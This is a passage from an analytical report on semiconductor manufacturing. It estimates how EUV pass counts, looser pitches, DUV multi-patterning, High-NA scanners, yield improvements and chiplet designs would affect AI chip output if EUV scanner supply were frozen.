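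The 25% gain also depends on every pass taking the same time. Suppose the five saved passes come from five layers that each took two exposures at 30 mJ/cm² and now take one at 60 mJ/cm². In the throughput model, an NXE:3800E then spends about 365 seconds on each wafer instead of 410, and capacity rises by only 12%.

### Why some layers need two passes

Transistors, contacts, wires and vias each need their own patterns, and each pattern needs its own mask. The wiring alone has more than a dozen layers, and the lowest five or so, starting with M0, are the densest.

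A low-NA scanner's 13-nanometre resolution corresponds to a pitch of 26 nanometres, below which a layer needs a second exposure. But Patel, Cozma and Ahmad (2023), in *EUV Requirements Halved?*, put the limit in production at about 32 nanometres for lines and higher for vias, given the resists of the time.

At tighter pitches, the usual solution is to print half the features, etch them into a hard film, coat the wafer with fresh resist and print the other half in the gaps. Each cycle can involve dozens of steps, so a second cycle roughly doubles the layer's lithography cost. Misalignment and random defects keep two exposures from quite halving the pitch. Patel and co-authors gave a practical limit of 21–23 nanometres.

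Besides pitch, another reason for a second mask is that the gap between the ends of two lines is hard to print. ASML data that Patel and colleagues cite show random defects rising exponentially once this gap falls below 27 nanometres in a single exposure. A factory can instead print long unbroken lines with one mask and cut them with another.

### Pass counts by node

Most public counts are analysts' estimates. The main sources for logic are Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*, AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* and WikiChip's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023). TSMC's *Excellent power, performance and area benefit; proven process maturity* says only that N6 uses more EUV layers than before. *Business model and capital allocation strategy* (Dassen, 2024) gives ASML's averages for logic and DRAM.

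| Process | EUV passes per wafer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7+ | up to 4 | Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC N6 | more than N7+ | TSMC, no number given |
| TSMC N5 | up to 14 | AnandTech |
| TSMC N3 (first version) | about 25 | WikiChip estimate |
| TSMC N3E | about 19 | WikiChip estimate |
| TSMC N2 | perhaps 20–25 | Inferred from ASML's averages |
| TSMC A16 and A14 | perhaps 25–30 | Inferred from ASML's averages |
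| Advanced logic, 2025 | 19–21 | ASML average |
| Advanced logic, 2030 | 25–30 | ASML projection |
| DRAM, 2025 | 5 | ASML average |
| DRAM, 2030 | 7–10 | ASML projection |

The sources usually call these figures "EUV layers", but the N3 counts appear to be exposures, because they fell when TSMC replaced double exposures with single ones. Patel's figure of 20 passes for a 3-nanometre wafer fits N3E.

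Reliable counts for N2, A16 and A14 are hard to find, so those rows are guesses. WikiChip expected N2 to add EUV layers much more slowly than the first N3 did. ASML's 2025 average is higher than the counts for N5 and N7+, so it probably describes the newest production lines rather than all advanced wafers.

ASML's averages count one High-NA exposure as two low-NA exposures. Dassen expected an advanced logic wafer in 2030 to have 4–6 High-NA exposures, which would count as 8–12 of the 25–30 and leave about 17 or 18 low-NA exposures. A factory without High-NA scanners would need to do the full 25–30 exposures on low-NA machines.

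Counts for individual DRAM generations are even less certain. On ASML's January 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked whether the 1c generation needs seven or eight EUV exposures. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet said the number of layers was rising but did not confirm a figure, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

### How TSMC cut passes between N3 and N3E

TSMC's first 3-nanometre process, now often called N3B, entered production in late 2022. It was expensive and had poor yields, according to *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022). TSMC loosened the tightest dimensions in N3E, a version planned for about a year later. The distance between neighbouring transistor gates, for example, grew from 45 to 48 nanometres. TSMC said it had replaced double EUV exposures with single ones on three critical layers.

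The estimated number of EUV exposures fell by six, from 25 to 19, although converting three layers should save only three. WikiChip explains the difference by assuming that each of TSMC's three layers includes a set of lines and a set of vias, which would mean that six patterns each lost one exposure. Patel and Ahmad name six: the contacts, the three lowest wiring layers and two via layers.

That list may include one layer too many. N3E's tightest wires have a pitch of 23 nanometres, which is finer than a low-NA scanner can resolve in one exposure, and SemiAnalysis later used that layer as an example of double patterning. Reports disagree about how much double patterning N3E still has. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*, reports that it has none, while Byrne, in *N3E Will Be TSMC's Main 3nm Node*, says only that it has fewer double-patterned layers than N3. A contributor to a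 SemiWiki forum argues that several remain and that the layers converted to single exposure need a high dose. At least one probably remains, given the 23-nanometre pitch.

In exchange, TSMC gave up some density. The first N3 process fits 1.7 times as many logic transistors into a given area as N5, and N3E fits 1.6 times as many, 6% fewer than N3. Cells of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, are 5% smaller on N3 than on N5, but on N3E they are the same size as on N5.

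If the number of EUV exposures per wafer fell from 25 to 19, the same scanners could expose 32% more wafers and, after accounting for the lower density, produce 24% more logic transistors. If TSMC saved only three exposures, the gains would be 14% in wafers and 7% in transistors. TSMC also expected N3E to have a better yield, which would further increase the number of working chips. The change was therefore worthwhile in either case, unless the new single exposures needed much higher doses.

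The move from N3 to N3E also shows that loosening pitches can take a long time. Designs for the first N3 process do not work on N3E, so chip designers have to redo them. A factory that loosened its pitches during a freeze would have to wait for its customers to redo their designs.

### Looser pitches and single exposures at existing nodes

Loosening a pitch saves one pass for each layer that no longer needs a second exposure. It also removes a cycle of deposition, etching and cleaning, along with the risk of misalignment between the two halves of the pattern. But it makes the chip larger. If each wafer needs 20 passes, removing one raises wafer capacity by 5.3%, so chip output rises only if the number of good chips per wafer falls by less than 5%.

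Some savings don't reduce density. TSMC's N4 is a revised version of N5 that uses fewer masks and takes up 6% less area, according to Patel and Ahmad, although they do not say how many of the removed masks were for EUV. Customers could keep N5's design rules when moving to N4, which takes less engineering work than a full redesign. N3P, a later version of N3E, recovers much of the density that N3E gave up by shrinking the whole pattern by about 2%. Shilov reports that this raises density by 4% for a chip that mixes logic, memory and analogue circuits, while keeping N3E's design rules.

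Better resists and masks can also let a factory print a layer in one exposure instead of two without loosening its pitch. TSMC's N5 is a good candidate because one of its EUV layers takes two exposures, presumably the layer with the tightest wires, which have a pitch of 28 nanometres. Lam Research's dry resist, which imec has qualified for wiring at this pitch, might let TSMC print that layer in one. N5 would then need 13 EUV exposures per wafer instead of 14, and wafer capacity would rise by about 8%.

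A higher dose in the single exposure reduces that gain. If the two exposures it replaces each used 30 mJ/cm², the gain disappears at about 97 mJ/cm². This method also cannot help layers with pitches below 26 nanometres, which are the most likely to need two passes at newer nodes.

### Pattern shaping

Pattern shaping stretches printed features in one direction, so a factory can print them with wide gaps and then close the gaps without a second mask. In 2023, Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, announced a machine for this called Sculpta.

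The factory exposes and develops the resist as usual, then etches the pattern through the coating under the resist. Sculpta then sweeps a ribbon of plasma across the wafer at an angle of up to 70 degrees from vertical. The plasma lengthens each opening by wearing away the sides that face along the beam's path. Applied Materials says the opening grows 20 times as much in that direction as in the other. The factory controls the length by adjusting the beam's time and angle, and can rotate the wafer to stretch openings along another axis.

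This could replace a second exposure by lengthening holes and slots until their corners nearly touch, or by bringing the ends of lines closer together. It cannot add lines or reduce the distance between parallel ones, so it does not help where a layer's pitch requires two masks.

Pattern shaping removes one of two EUV passes on each layer where it works. Applied Materials estimates that a second EUV cycle costs about $70 per wafer and that its machine saves about $50 of this, which implies that shaping costs about $20. For a factory that starts 100,000 wafers a month, it estimates that the machine saves $250 million of the $350 million in equipment costs per layer. These are the seller's figures, and Patel and colleagues write that their own figures differ.

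Sculpta could either reduce defects or add them. Applied Materials says it can remove more than 90% of the bridges that random exposure errors leave across a gap. But yield can fall if a badly chosen angle leaves some structures in the shadow of others, or if the layers of film wear away at different rates, so that the walls of the openings are not straight.

Patel and his co-authors estimated that 2-nanometre-class nodes could have more than 10 steps of EUV double patterning without Sculpta. If shaping replaced the second exposure on three layers of a wafer that needs 25 EUV passes, the same scanners could process 14% more wafers. The first customer had worked with Applied Materials since about 2017 and planned to use Sculpta for wiring on a node due to enter volume production in late 2024 or 2025. This is good evidence of serious interest, but it doesn't show how many passes shaping saves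 in production. ASML doesn't make Sculpta, so chipmakers could still buy more of the machines during a freeze on EUV scanners.

### Moving layers back to DUV

A factory can also save EUV passes by printing a layer with DUV scanners. The best DUV scanners resolve about 38 nanometres, or a pitch of 76, so the factory has to multiply the pattern to print finer lines. In the most common method, it prints widely spaced guide lines, deposits a thin film on their sides and removes the guides. Each guide leaves two lines of film, which halves the pitch to 38 nanometres. Repeating the process halves the pitch again, to 19. Further exposures cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps.

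Moving a layer from EUV to DUV removes all its EUV passes but adds many other steps. Tom's Hardware reports a comparison for a 7-nanometre chip in which replacing each EUV step takes nearly four DUV steps. Suppose a factory moves two of a 3-nanometre wafer's 20 EUV passes to DUV at that ratio. Its EUV capacity would then allow 11% more wafers, but each wafer's other lithography steps would rise from about 50, by Patel's count, to about 58. Across the larger number of wafers, total DUV work would rise by 29%.

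Factories would need more DUV scanners to do this, and a freeze on EUV would not stop them from buying some. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners, its most advanced DUV type, in 2026 and was looking into raising capacity by 30% in both 2027 and 2028. But chipmakers already want these machines for other layers, and each extra DUV step also needs etching equipment, deposition equipment and floor space.

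Yield would probably fall as well. TSMC made the opposite change with N6, using EUV to replace some of N7's DUV steps. It says that customers who moved their N7 designs to N6 without changing the chip's size got better yields because the process was simpler and used fewer masks. Going back to DUV would reverse some of that improvement.

Chinese factories use DUV multi-patterning to produce 7-nanometre chips, as the host noted in the interview with Patel. It is less practical for the densest layers of a 3-nanometre chip, so factories would probably switch the EUV layers with the loosest pitches to DUV first.

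DRAM makers may have the best opportunity to use fewer EUV exposures. According to StatementDog's transcript, they have been replacing DUV multi-patterning with single EUV exposures, so they have recent experience of printing similar layers without EUV. Moving one EUV pass per DRAM wafer to DUV would eliminate 170,000 of the EUV passes needed for Patel's gigawatt of AI data centre, or 8.5% of the total.

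### High-NA scanners

High-NA scanners can print some patterns in one exposure that take two or more on a low-NA machine. Fouquet said in April 2026 that DRAM and logic customers had reported going from three EUV masks to one, and that the number of process steps could fall from 100 to 10 (ASML). The step count presumably covers only the layers concerned, since a whole wafer needs far more than 100 steps. These are probably among the best cases. For planning, ASML assumes that one High-NA exposure replaces two low-NA ones, and Storms estimates that High-NA reduces the patterning cost of critical layers by 20–35%.

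High-NA could also help beyond today's nodes. Fouquet said resist suppliers had shown results for logic wiring down to a pitch of 18 nanometres. Low-NA scanners can't print wiring that fine even with two exposures, according to the 2023 estimate.

Intel provides the first evidence from a commercial product. In July 2026, ASML announced that Intel had qualified certain layers of its 18A process on both High-NA and low-NA scanners. Intel was using the High-NA scanners for some of its Panther Lake laptop processors, with yields matching those of the low-NA scanners. Intel's manufacturing chief, Naga Chandrasekaran, said that the extra option was increasing output. This shows that High-NA can produce saleable chips, but ASML did not name the layers or claim that they needed fewer exposures. If the layers already take only one low-NA exposure, the High-NA scanners add capacity without reducing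 the number of exposures per wafer.

A drawback of the larger aperture for big chips is that each exposure covers less area. The aperture lets the optics accept light from a wider range of angles, so with the usual fourfold reduction, light travelling to the mask would overlap with light reflected from it. ASML therefore built optics that shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other. Masks stayed the same size, so each exposure covers only 26 by 16.5 millimetres, half the area of a low-NA field.

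Most phone processors and DRAM chips fit in High-NA's smaller field, but the largest AI processors nearly fill a low-NA field. To print one of these with High-NA, the factory must either join two exposures from different masks, with wires that line up across the seam, or divide the design into chiplets. With joined exposures, each part of the wafer still receives light only once, so the exposure time does not double. But the scanner has to step between about twice as many fields and change masks, which offsets some of the time saved.

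Under a freeze, only High-NA machines that ASML had already delivered could save passes. If the 13 scanners running or on their way in September 2026 each reached 500,000 passes a year, they could replace about 13 million low-NA passes, or 8% of the estimated world total. At their recent rate, they could replace 2.5%. A later freeze would leave more of these machines in use.

AI chips would benefit less than these totals suggest. TSMC's roadmap does not include High-NA for any node through 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). That covers A16, due in 2027, and A14, due in 2028. Chips made by Intel and Samsung, and possibly DRAM, would benefit first.

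### The trend towards more EUV layers

Chipmakers have so far used EUV mainly to shrink features, and Fouquet expects them to use significantly more of it at each new node in both logic and DRAM (Bits&Chips). According to StatementDog, he told investors in January 2026 that AI processors were moving from 4-nanometre processes to 3-nanometre ones, which need more lithography. If that move raises the number of EUV passes per wafer from 14 (N5) to 19 (N3E), the same scanners can expose 26% fewer wafers.

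ASML projects that an advanced logic wafer will need 25–30 EUV passes in 2030, up from 20 in 2025. Wafer output from a fixed number of passes would then fall by a further 20–33%. For DRAM, an increase from 5 passes to 7–10 would reduce output by 29–50%. Part of the DRAM increase comes from a new cell layout called 4F², which packs memory cells more tightly but needs more EUV and DUV exposures. Denser chips can still make up for the lost wafers by providing more computing power or memory per wafer.

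These projections come from the company that sells the scanners, and they assume that customers can keep buying them. Van Gerven (2024), in *ASML Investor Day takeaways*, notes that DRAM would need fewer exposures if its makers adopt High-NA. A freeze would largely rule out that option, but it would also make each EUV exposure more valuable, which would encourage chipmakers to stay at older nodes longer, loosen pitches and use more DUV.

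A factory that stays at its current node could plausibly cut one or two of 20 EUV passes over several years by simplifying its process, which would raise wafer capacity by 5–11%. Cutting four would raise capacity by 25%, but the factory would also have to replace some EUV passes with DUV and accept somewhat lower density. Those changes would require redesigned chips and many new machines other than EUV scanners, so they would probably take at least two or three years.

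## Yield, die size and chiplets

When a finished chip fails, the EUV exposures spent on it are wasted. Chipmakers can therefore get more computing power from the same wafers by improving yield, the share of chips that work well enough to sell. Companies sell most of the largest AI processors that have defects, with the faulty parts switched off. Improving yield would therefore help less than the simplest yield formula suggests, since it counts more than half of these processors as failures. A larger saving could come from building processors out of chiplets and using the newest process only for those that do the computing, as AMD already does.

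### From defects to yield

Defect density is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre of wafer. Dust, scratches and random printing errors all contribute. A chip with area A on a process with defect density D has A × D defects on average. To find the chance that it has none, divide the chip into n tiny squares, each with a probability of AD/n of containing a defect. The chance that every square is clean is (1 − AD/n)ⁿ, which approaches an exponential as the squares shrink:

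**yield = e^(−A × D)**

At 0.1 defects per cm², an 8 cm² chip has 0.8 defects on average and a yield of 45%. A 2 cm² chiplet has a yield of 82%. Halving the defect density raises these yields to 67% and 90%, so the factory gets 49% more large chips but only 11% more chiplets.

Splitting a large chip into four chiplets saves silicon because manufacturers can test the chiplets before assembly and discard only the bad ones. A defect then wastes 2 cm² of silicon instead of 8. Defects are just as common, so the chance that four neighbouring chiplets all work is still 0.82⁴, or 45%, the same as for the large chip.

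Small chips also waste less area at the wafer's round edge. By a common approximation, a 300-millimetre wafer holds about 65 whole chips of 8 cm² or 306 of 2 cm², so the chiplets use 18% more of its area. *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), by the American AI chipmaker Cerebras, assumes that 72 chips of 8.14 cm² fit on a wafer, which would reduce the advantage to about 5%.

The exponential formula assumes that defects land independently, but real defects tend to cluster. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) therefore uses a negative binomial model, which *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) gives as:

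**yield = (1 + A × D ÷ c)^(−c)**

A smaller c means more clustering, and a very large c gives the exponential formula. Clustering raises yield because several defects often hit the same chip, which one defect would have ruined anyway. With c set to 3 for illustration, the 8 cm² chip yields 49% and the chiplet still yields 82%. Halving the defect density then increases the number of good chips by 40% and the number of good chiplets by 10%. The correction for clustering is small for chiplets, so the calculations below use the exponential formula.

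### Selling chips with faulty parts

AI processors contain many copies of the same computing unit, and a chip can still work with some of them switched off. NVIDIA's H100 processor has an area of 814 mm² and contains 144 of these units (NVIDIA, 2022). The main version uses 132 of them, and a version on a plug-in card uses 114.

Random defects alone cannot explain so many spares. At 0.1 defects per cm², only about one H100 in 700 would have more than four defects. The spares probably also let Nvidia switch off units that are slow or use too much power.

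Spare units do not help if a defect hits a part the chip has only one of. Cerebras estimates that caches, memory controllers and the on-chip network may take up half of a large processor, though designers can build some spare capacity into those parts too. Yield therefore depends on the vulnerable area, where a defect ruins the whole chip. Companies do not publish this figure, so the table covers several values and assumes that spare units compensate for all other defects.

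| Chip | Yield at 0.2 defects per cm² | At 0.1 | At 0.05 | Gain from halving 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm², all vulnerable | 20% | 45% | 67% | 49% |
| 8 cm², half vulnerable | 45% | 67% | 82% | 22% |
| 8 cm², a quarter vulnerable | 67% | 82% | 90% | 11% |
| 2 cm², all vulnerable | 67% | 82% | 90% | 11% |
| 2 cm², a quarter vulnerable | 90% | 95% | 98% | 3% |

If only a quarter of a large chip is vulnerable to defects, it yields as well as a chiplet a quarter of its size with no spares. Splitting the large chip into four would then raise yield from 82% to 95%, which gives 16% more good silicon, compared with 82% more if the chip had no spares.

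Cerebras's processor is an extreme example. It covers 46,225 mm², most of a wafer, and would have about 46 defects at this density, so the basic formula gives it practically no chance of working. But each of its 970,000 cores is only about 0.05 mm², so a defect disables very little, and Cerebras sells the chip with 900,000 cores running.

A process with fewer defects could also let companies switch on more of the units they already print. Running all 144 units would give an H100 9% more computing power at the same clock speed. AMD's MI300X has 320 units, according to Wccftech's *AMD Instinct MI300X & MI300A AI Accelerators Detailed*, and AMD (2024) lists 304 as active, so it could gain 5%. Its successor, the MI350 series, runs 32 of the 36 units on each compute chiplet, so it could gain 12.5%.

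These are upper limits, and chipmakers also leave units off for reasons other than defects. According to Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026), AMD engineer Ramasamy Adaikkalavan said the choice of 32 was intentional because software can divide work more evenly when the number of units is a power of two.

### Defect densities at TSMC

TSMC has published few absolute numbers, and none for its newest processes.

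| Process | Stage | Defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| N7 | Three quarters into volume production, 2019 | 0.09 |
| N5 | Early volume production, August 2020 | 0.10–0.11 |
| N3E | About two quarters into volume production, May 2024 | About the same as N5 at that age |
| N3P | Before volume production, May 2024 | Yield close to N3E's |
| N2 | Two quarters before mass production, April 2025 | Lower than N3, N5 and N7 at that stage |

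The N7 and N5 figures come from *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020), which reported that TSMC expected N5 to fall below 0.10 in the following quarter. The comparison for the 3-nanometre processes comes from *TSMC* (Shilov, 2024) and would put N3E near 0.10 in spring 2024.

TSMC showed only relative defect-density curves for N2, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. Defect density fell steeply on every node as production grew. N5 improved fastest early on and N7 more gradually, while N2 followed a path close to N3's. TSMC said the main drivers were production volume and product variety, because both help engineers find and correct problems sooner.

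N2 has since entered production, and TSMC said in 2026 that N2's yield was improving faster than N3's had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026). TSMC was starting N2 production in five factory phases within a year, each producing its own defect data. A freeze would stop much of that expansion and so might slow yield gains, but factories already running would continue to improve.

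Other chipmakers may have more room to improve yields. *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium* cites a report that yields on Samsung's 2-nanometre process had reached the mid-50s per cent. That figure is hard to interpret without a chip size, but for a 1 cm² chip with no spares it would imply about 0.6 defects per cm². Halving the defect density would raise output by about 35%.

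### How much yield could still improve

The current defect density of N5 is uncertain. Cerebras used a figure of 0.1 defects per cm² in January 2025, citing unnamed reports, but TSMC had expected to do better than that by late 2020. The figure is probably old, since otherwise N5 would have barely improved in four years. *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026) summarises a TSMC presentation that described consistent improvements in defect density, even for chips larger than 500 mm², which also suggests that N5's defect density is now below 0.1 per cm².

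Suppose that N5 and N3 now have 0.07 defects per cm² and that TSMC can reduce this by another quarter. An 8 cm² processor with between a quarter and half of its area vulnerable to defects would then yield 4–7% more working chips. Even eliminating defects entirely would add only 15–32%. Phone processors of about 1 cm² would gain less than 2% from the one-quarter reduction, because 93% of them would already work without spare circuits.

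Reducing defects would raise output more at a new node. If N2 started at 0.2 defects per cm² and fell to 0.1, output of the same large processor would rise by 22–49%. Chiplets reduce this benefit because their yields are high from the start. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chiplets, uses 0.5 defects per cm² for most of its 3-nanometre calculations. At that density, and with no spares, an 8 cm² chip would yield 2% and a 2 cm² chiplet 37%. In the model, the best chiplet size changes as a process matures.

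### Keeping cache and input-output off the newest process

Chiplets can save EUV capacity even when yield is perfect, because some circuits can stay on an older node that needs fewer EUV passes. Computing circuits shrink considerably at each new node, but cache memory and the circuits that communicate with other chips shrink much less. SRAM cells did not shrink between N5 and N3E, so the same amount of cache uses 36% more EUV capacity on N3E, which needs about 19 EUV passes per wafer instead of 14.

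AMD puts cache and interconnects on an older process than its compute chiplets. In the MI300X, eight N5 compute chiplets sit on four input-output (I/O) chiplets made on a 6-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *AMD MI300 Family Adopts 3D Packaging*. For the MI350 series, AMD moved the compute chiplets to N3P but kept the I/O chiplets on N6, because their large cache and interconnects would not benefit fully from a newer process. ServeTheHome's *AMD Dives Deep on CDNA 4 Architecture and MI350 Accelerator* (2025) also reports that AMD saw few benefits in moving the I/O chiplets.

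The MI355X, the fastest version, shows how much N3P silicon this saves. Its eight compute chiplets measure 110 mm² each, or 880 mm² in total, and together perform 5 petaflops (5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second) with 8-bit numbers, or one petaflop per 176 mm².

AMD's published descriptions do not give the area of the two I/O chiplets. Each must cover at least about 440 mm², because four compute chiplets sit on top of it, and at most 858 mm², the largest area a scanner can print in one field. The pair therefore covers between about 880 and 1,716 mm².

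The table compares the MI355X with a hypothetical version that has the same circuits entirely on N3P, assuming the cache and I/O circuits would shrink by 0% to 30%. It multiplies each chip's area by its number of EUV passes. The number for N3P is 19, which is the estimate for N3E, and the number for N6 is assumed to be 5, one more than the maximum for N7+.

| | MI355X as built | Everything on N3P |
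|---|---|---|
| N3P area (mm²) | 880 | 1,500–2,600 |
| N3P area per petaflop (mm²) | 176 | 300–520 |
| N6 area (mm²) | 880–1,720 | 0 |
| EUV use (cm² × passes) | 211–253 | 284–493 |

Using the older N6 process reduces N3P area by roughly 120–340 mm² per petaflop, or 41–66%. Total EUV use falls by only 26–49% because N6 also needs EUV.

Chipmakers could reduce EUV use further by moving the I/O chiplets from N6 to its predecessor, N7, which TSMC makes without EUV. Under the same assumptions, that would cut the MI355X's remaining EUV use by 21–34%. It would require more DUV steps and some redesign, and N7 is slightly less dense than N6. AMD has little reason to do this while EUV capacity for N6 is available, but a freeze could change that.

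### What chiplets cost

**Area and energy.** Chiplets need extra circuits to exchange data, and moving data between chips takes more energy than moving it within one. If these circuits added 10% to the area of each 2 cm² chiplet, the 16% yield gain from splitting a large processor with spares would shrink to about 6%. A packaging yield of 98% would reduce it further, to about 3%, so splitting a chip for yield alone is hardly worthwhile on a mature process. AMD's approach saves much more because the I/O chiplets use fewer EUV passes.

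AMD combined four I/O chiplets into two for its MI350 series, removing circuits that had translated data between them and using the space for wider connections. Those connections run at lower voltages and frequencies, which helped increase memory bandwidth per watt by a factor of 1.3, according to Tom's Hardware. Making the chiplets bigger lowers yield only slightly on N6, because the process is mature, and takes little EUV capacity, because each wafer needs few EUV passes.

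**Packaging yield.** One faulty connection made during assembly can waste all the good chips in a package. An MI350 processor contains eight compute chiplets, two I/O chiplets and eight stacks of memory. If each of these 18 parts had a 99% chance of being attached successfully, only 83% of packages would work. For 98% of packages to work, each part would need a success rate of about 99.9%.

TSMC appears to have reached that level for at least part of the process. Design & Reuse reports yields above 98% for TSMC's largest CoWoS packages, which place processors and memory side by side on a silicon base 5.5 times the size of a scanner's field. That figure may not include stacking chiplets vertically. Intel's competing EMIB-T packaging reportedly reached about 90%.

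High packaging yields also reduce costs. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) models two AI processor designs that cost 1.62 and 2.46 times as much to package as a single large chip when 99% of the connections between chiplets work. With nearly perfect connections, the ratios fall to 1.28 and 1.63. Cheaper silicon can offset the extra packaging cost, since the chips account for most of the manufacturing cost.

TSMC is expanding capacity for CoWoS packaging by 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, and for SoIC, its method of stacking chips, by 90% a year. Packaging does not need EUV scanners, so both could keep growing without new ones, although packaging could still limit the whole supply chain.

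SoIC capacity is much smaller than CoWoS capacity. Tom's Hardware cites reports that one TSMC site could approach 10,000 SoIC wafers a month and that part of another may add 12,000, while a single CoWoS site should exceed 40,000 by late 2026. If many companies adopted AMD's stacked design at once, they would probably have to wait for SoIC capacity. They could instead place I/O chiplets beside the compute chiplets, which avoids stacking but makes the package larger.

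### How much of this saving remains

AMD already has most of these gains. At 0.1 defects per cm², its 110 mm² compute chiplets would yield 90% even without spares, and 97% if only a quarter of their area were vulnerable to defects. In the second case, halving the defect density would add little more than 1%. AMD's next generation, the MI400 series, moves to N2.

Nvidia has more left to gain. The H100 puts computing, cache and I/O on one large chip. Its successor, Blackwell, joins two large chips made on the same 4-nanometre process. Vera, the general-purpose processor that accompanies Nvidia's Rubin chips, uses N3P for all its silicon, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack chips in a later generation called Feynman, so it may make part of the saving anyway.

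It is less clear how much other companies save. SemiAnalysis reports that Google's TPU v7 uses N3E and Amazon's Trainium3 uses N3P, but this does not show whether their I/O circuits are on separate chips. TSMC expects shipments of chips larger than 500 mm² to rise sixfold between 2022 and 2026, so large chips remain common. AI processor wafers should rise elevenfold over the same period, but the two figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not prove a shift to smaller chips.

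Suppose an N3E processor covers 8 cm², half of which is cache and I/O. Moving that half to N6 chiplets, and adding 10% to the compute area for links, would reduce EUV use per processor by 26–32%. The same number of EUV wafer passes could then make 36–47% more processors. The real gain would be smaller, more plausibly 20–30%, because some cache must stay close to the computing units and some packages would fail.

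If half of the EUV capacity for AI processors goes to designs that could still make this change, making it would raise total AI processor output by 10–15%. The change would take at least one new product generation. N3 capacity is already scarce, which gives companies a reason to switch even without a freeze, so some of this gain will probably have been made before a freeze begins.

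## Which process node gives the most AI compute per exposure

A newer node fits more computing circuits on each wafer, but the wafer usually needs more EUV passes. These two effects nearly cancel out across N5, N3E and N2, so the three nodes give similar AI compute per EUV exposure. TSMC makes N7 without EUV, so an AI system built on it would need EUV mainly for its memory. The extra AI compute N7 could provide depends on how well many weaker chips can work together.

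### Compute per wafer pass

The measure that matters when EUV is scarce is:

**compute per wafer pass = good chips per wafer × operations per second per chip ÷ EUV passes per wafer**

A denser process makes the same chip design smaller, so more chips fit on a wafer. A newer node therefore gives more compute per exposure when its gain in density, multiplied by any gain in clock speed, exceeds the increase in passes per wafer. From N5 to N3E, passes rise by 36%, from about 14 to 19. Logic circuits become 60% denser, which more than offsets the extra passes. But a whole chip becomes only 30% denser, because its memory and analogue circuits shrink much less, so density alone does not offset them.

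TSMC's density figure for a whole chip assumes 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, according to AnandTech's *TSMC's Roadmap at a Glance*. The table's gains for N3E and N2 come from that article, and those for N7+ and N5 come from AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Process Technology*. TSMC said that N5 logic was 1.8 times as dense as N7 logic, but Patel and Ahmad put the real figure at about 1.5. Designers can choose the full speed gain, the full power saving, or part of each.

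| Process | Compared with | Density | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| N7+ | N7 | 1.2× (logic) | +10% | −15% | up to 4 |
| N5 | N7 | 1.5–1.8× (logic) | +15% | −30% | 14 |
| N3E | N5 | 1.6× (logic), 1.3× (whole chip) | +18% | −34% | 19 |
| N2 | N3E | 1.15× (whole chip) | +10–15% | −25–30% | 20–25 (inferred) |

The pass count for N2 is the least certain figure here. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) puts Samsung's 3-nanometre process at 20 EUV layers and its 2-nanometre process at 30% more. The same increase would take TSMC from 19 passes to about 25, the top of the range. TSMC lists slightly larger gains for N2P, which it expects most 2-nanometre customers to use, including about 20% more density than N3E.

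The next table uses these figures to calculate relative compute, with N5 set to 1. The calculation assumes the same design, clock speed and yield on every node. The upper values for N3E and N2 are for chips made entirely of logic.

| Process | Compute per wafer | Compute per EUV pass | Compute per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 0.56–0.66 | no EUV passes | 0.7 |
| N7+ | 0.67–0.79 | 2.3–2.8 | 0.8 |
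| N5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N3E | 1.3–1.6 | 0.96–1.18 | 1.5 |
| N2 | 1.5–1.8 | 0.84–1.29 | 2.0–2.2 |

The ranges of compute per EUV pass for N5, N3E and N2 overlap, so none of the three is clearly best. N7+ gives more than twice as much compute per pass as N5 because it uses EUV for few layers. N7 uses no EUV, so it has no compute-per-pass figure, and DUV scanners, factory space and electricity limit its output instead.

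If designers take the full speed gain instead of the power saving, N3E provides 13–39% more compute per pass than N5, and N2 provides 9–75% more. However, a new process starts with lower yields, and its passes may take longer. If doses rise by 32% per node, as the IRDS roadmap projects, an NXE:3800E needs about 20% more time for a pass that used 60 mJ/cm² at the previous node.

### What real processors show

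Published chip speeds exaggerate the gains from newer process nodes because Nvidia has also switched to numbers with fewer bits. Circuits that multiply 8-bit numbers are smaller than those for 16-bit numbers, so more of them fit on a chip. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, performs 0.312 petaflops with 16-bit numbers. Rubin performs up to 50 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, 160 times as much, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*.

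Rubin performs 4 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, 13 times as much as the A100. But a Rubin processor contains two large compute chips and an A100 only one, so the gain per chip is 6.4 times. The move from N7 to N3E accounts for a factor of roughly 2 to 4, depending on the mix of circuits and how much of the speed gain Nvidia used. The rest comes from better design, some of which would also work on N7.

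The same method gives compute per pass for Nvidia's EUV-made chips. An H100, made on an N5-family process, performs about 1 petaflop with 16-bit numbers and 2 with 8-bit. A wafer holds about 65 chips of this size. At a yield of 67%, which is plausible for a mature process, the H100 provides 3.1 petaflops per EUV pass at 16 bits and Rubin provides 4.6, or 47% more. At 8 bits, Rubin provides 3.2 times as much as the H100. The process alone can explain a gain of at most about 40%, so most of the 8-bit improvement must come from Nvidia giving more of the chip to 8-bit circuits.

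### How many passes a gigawatt needs

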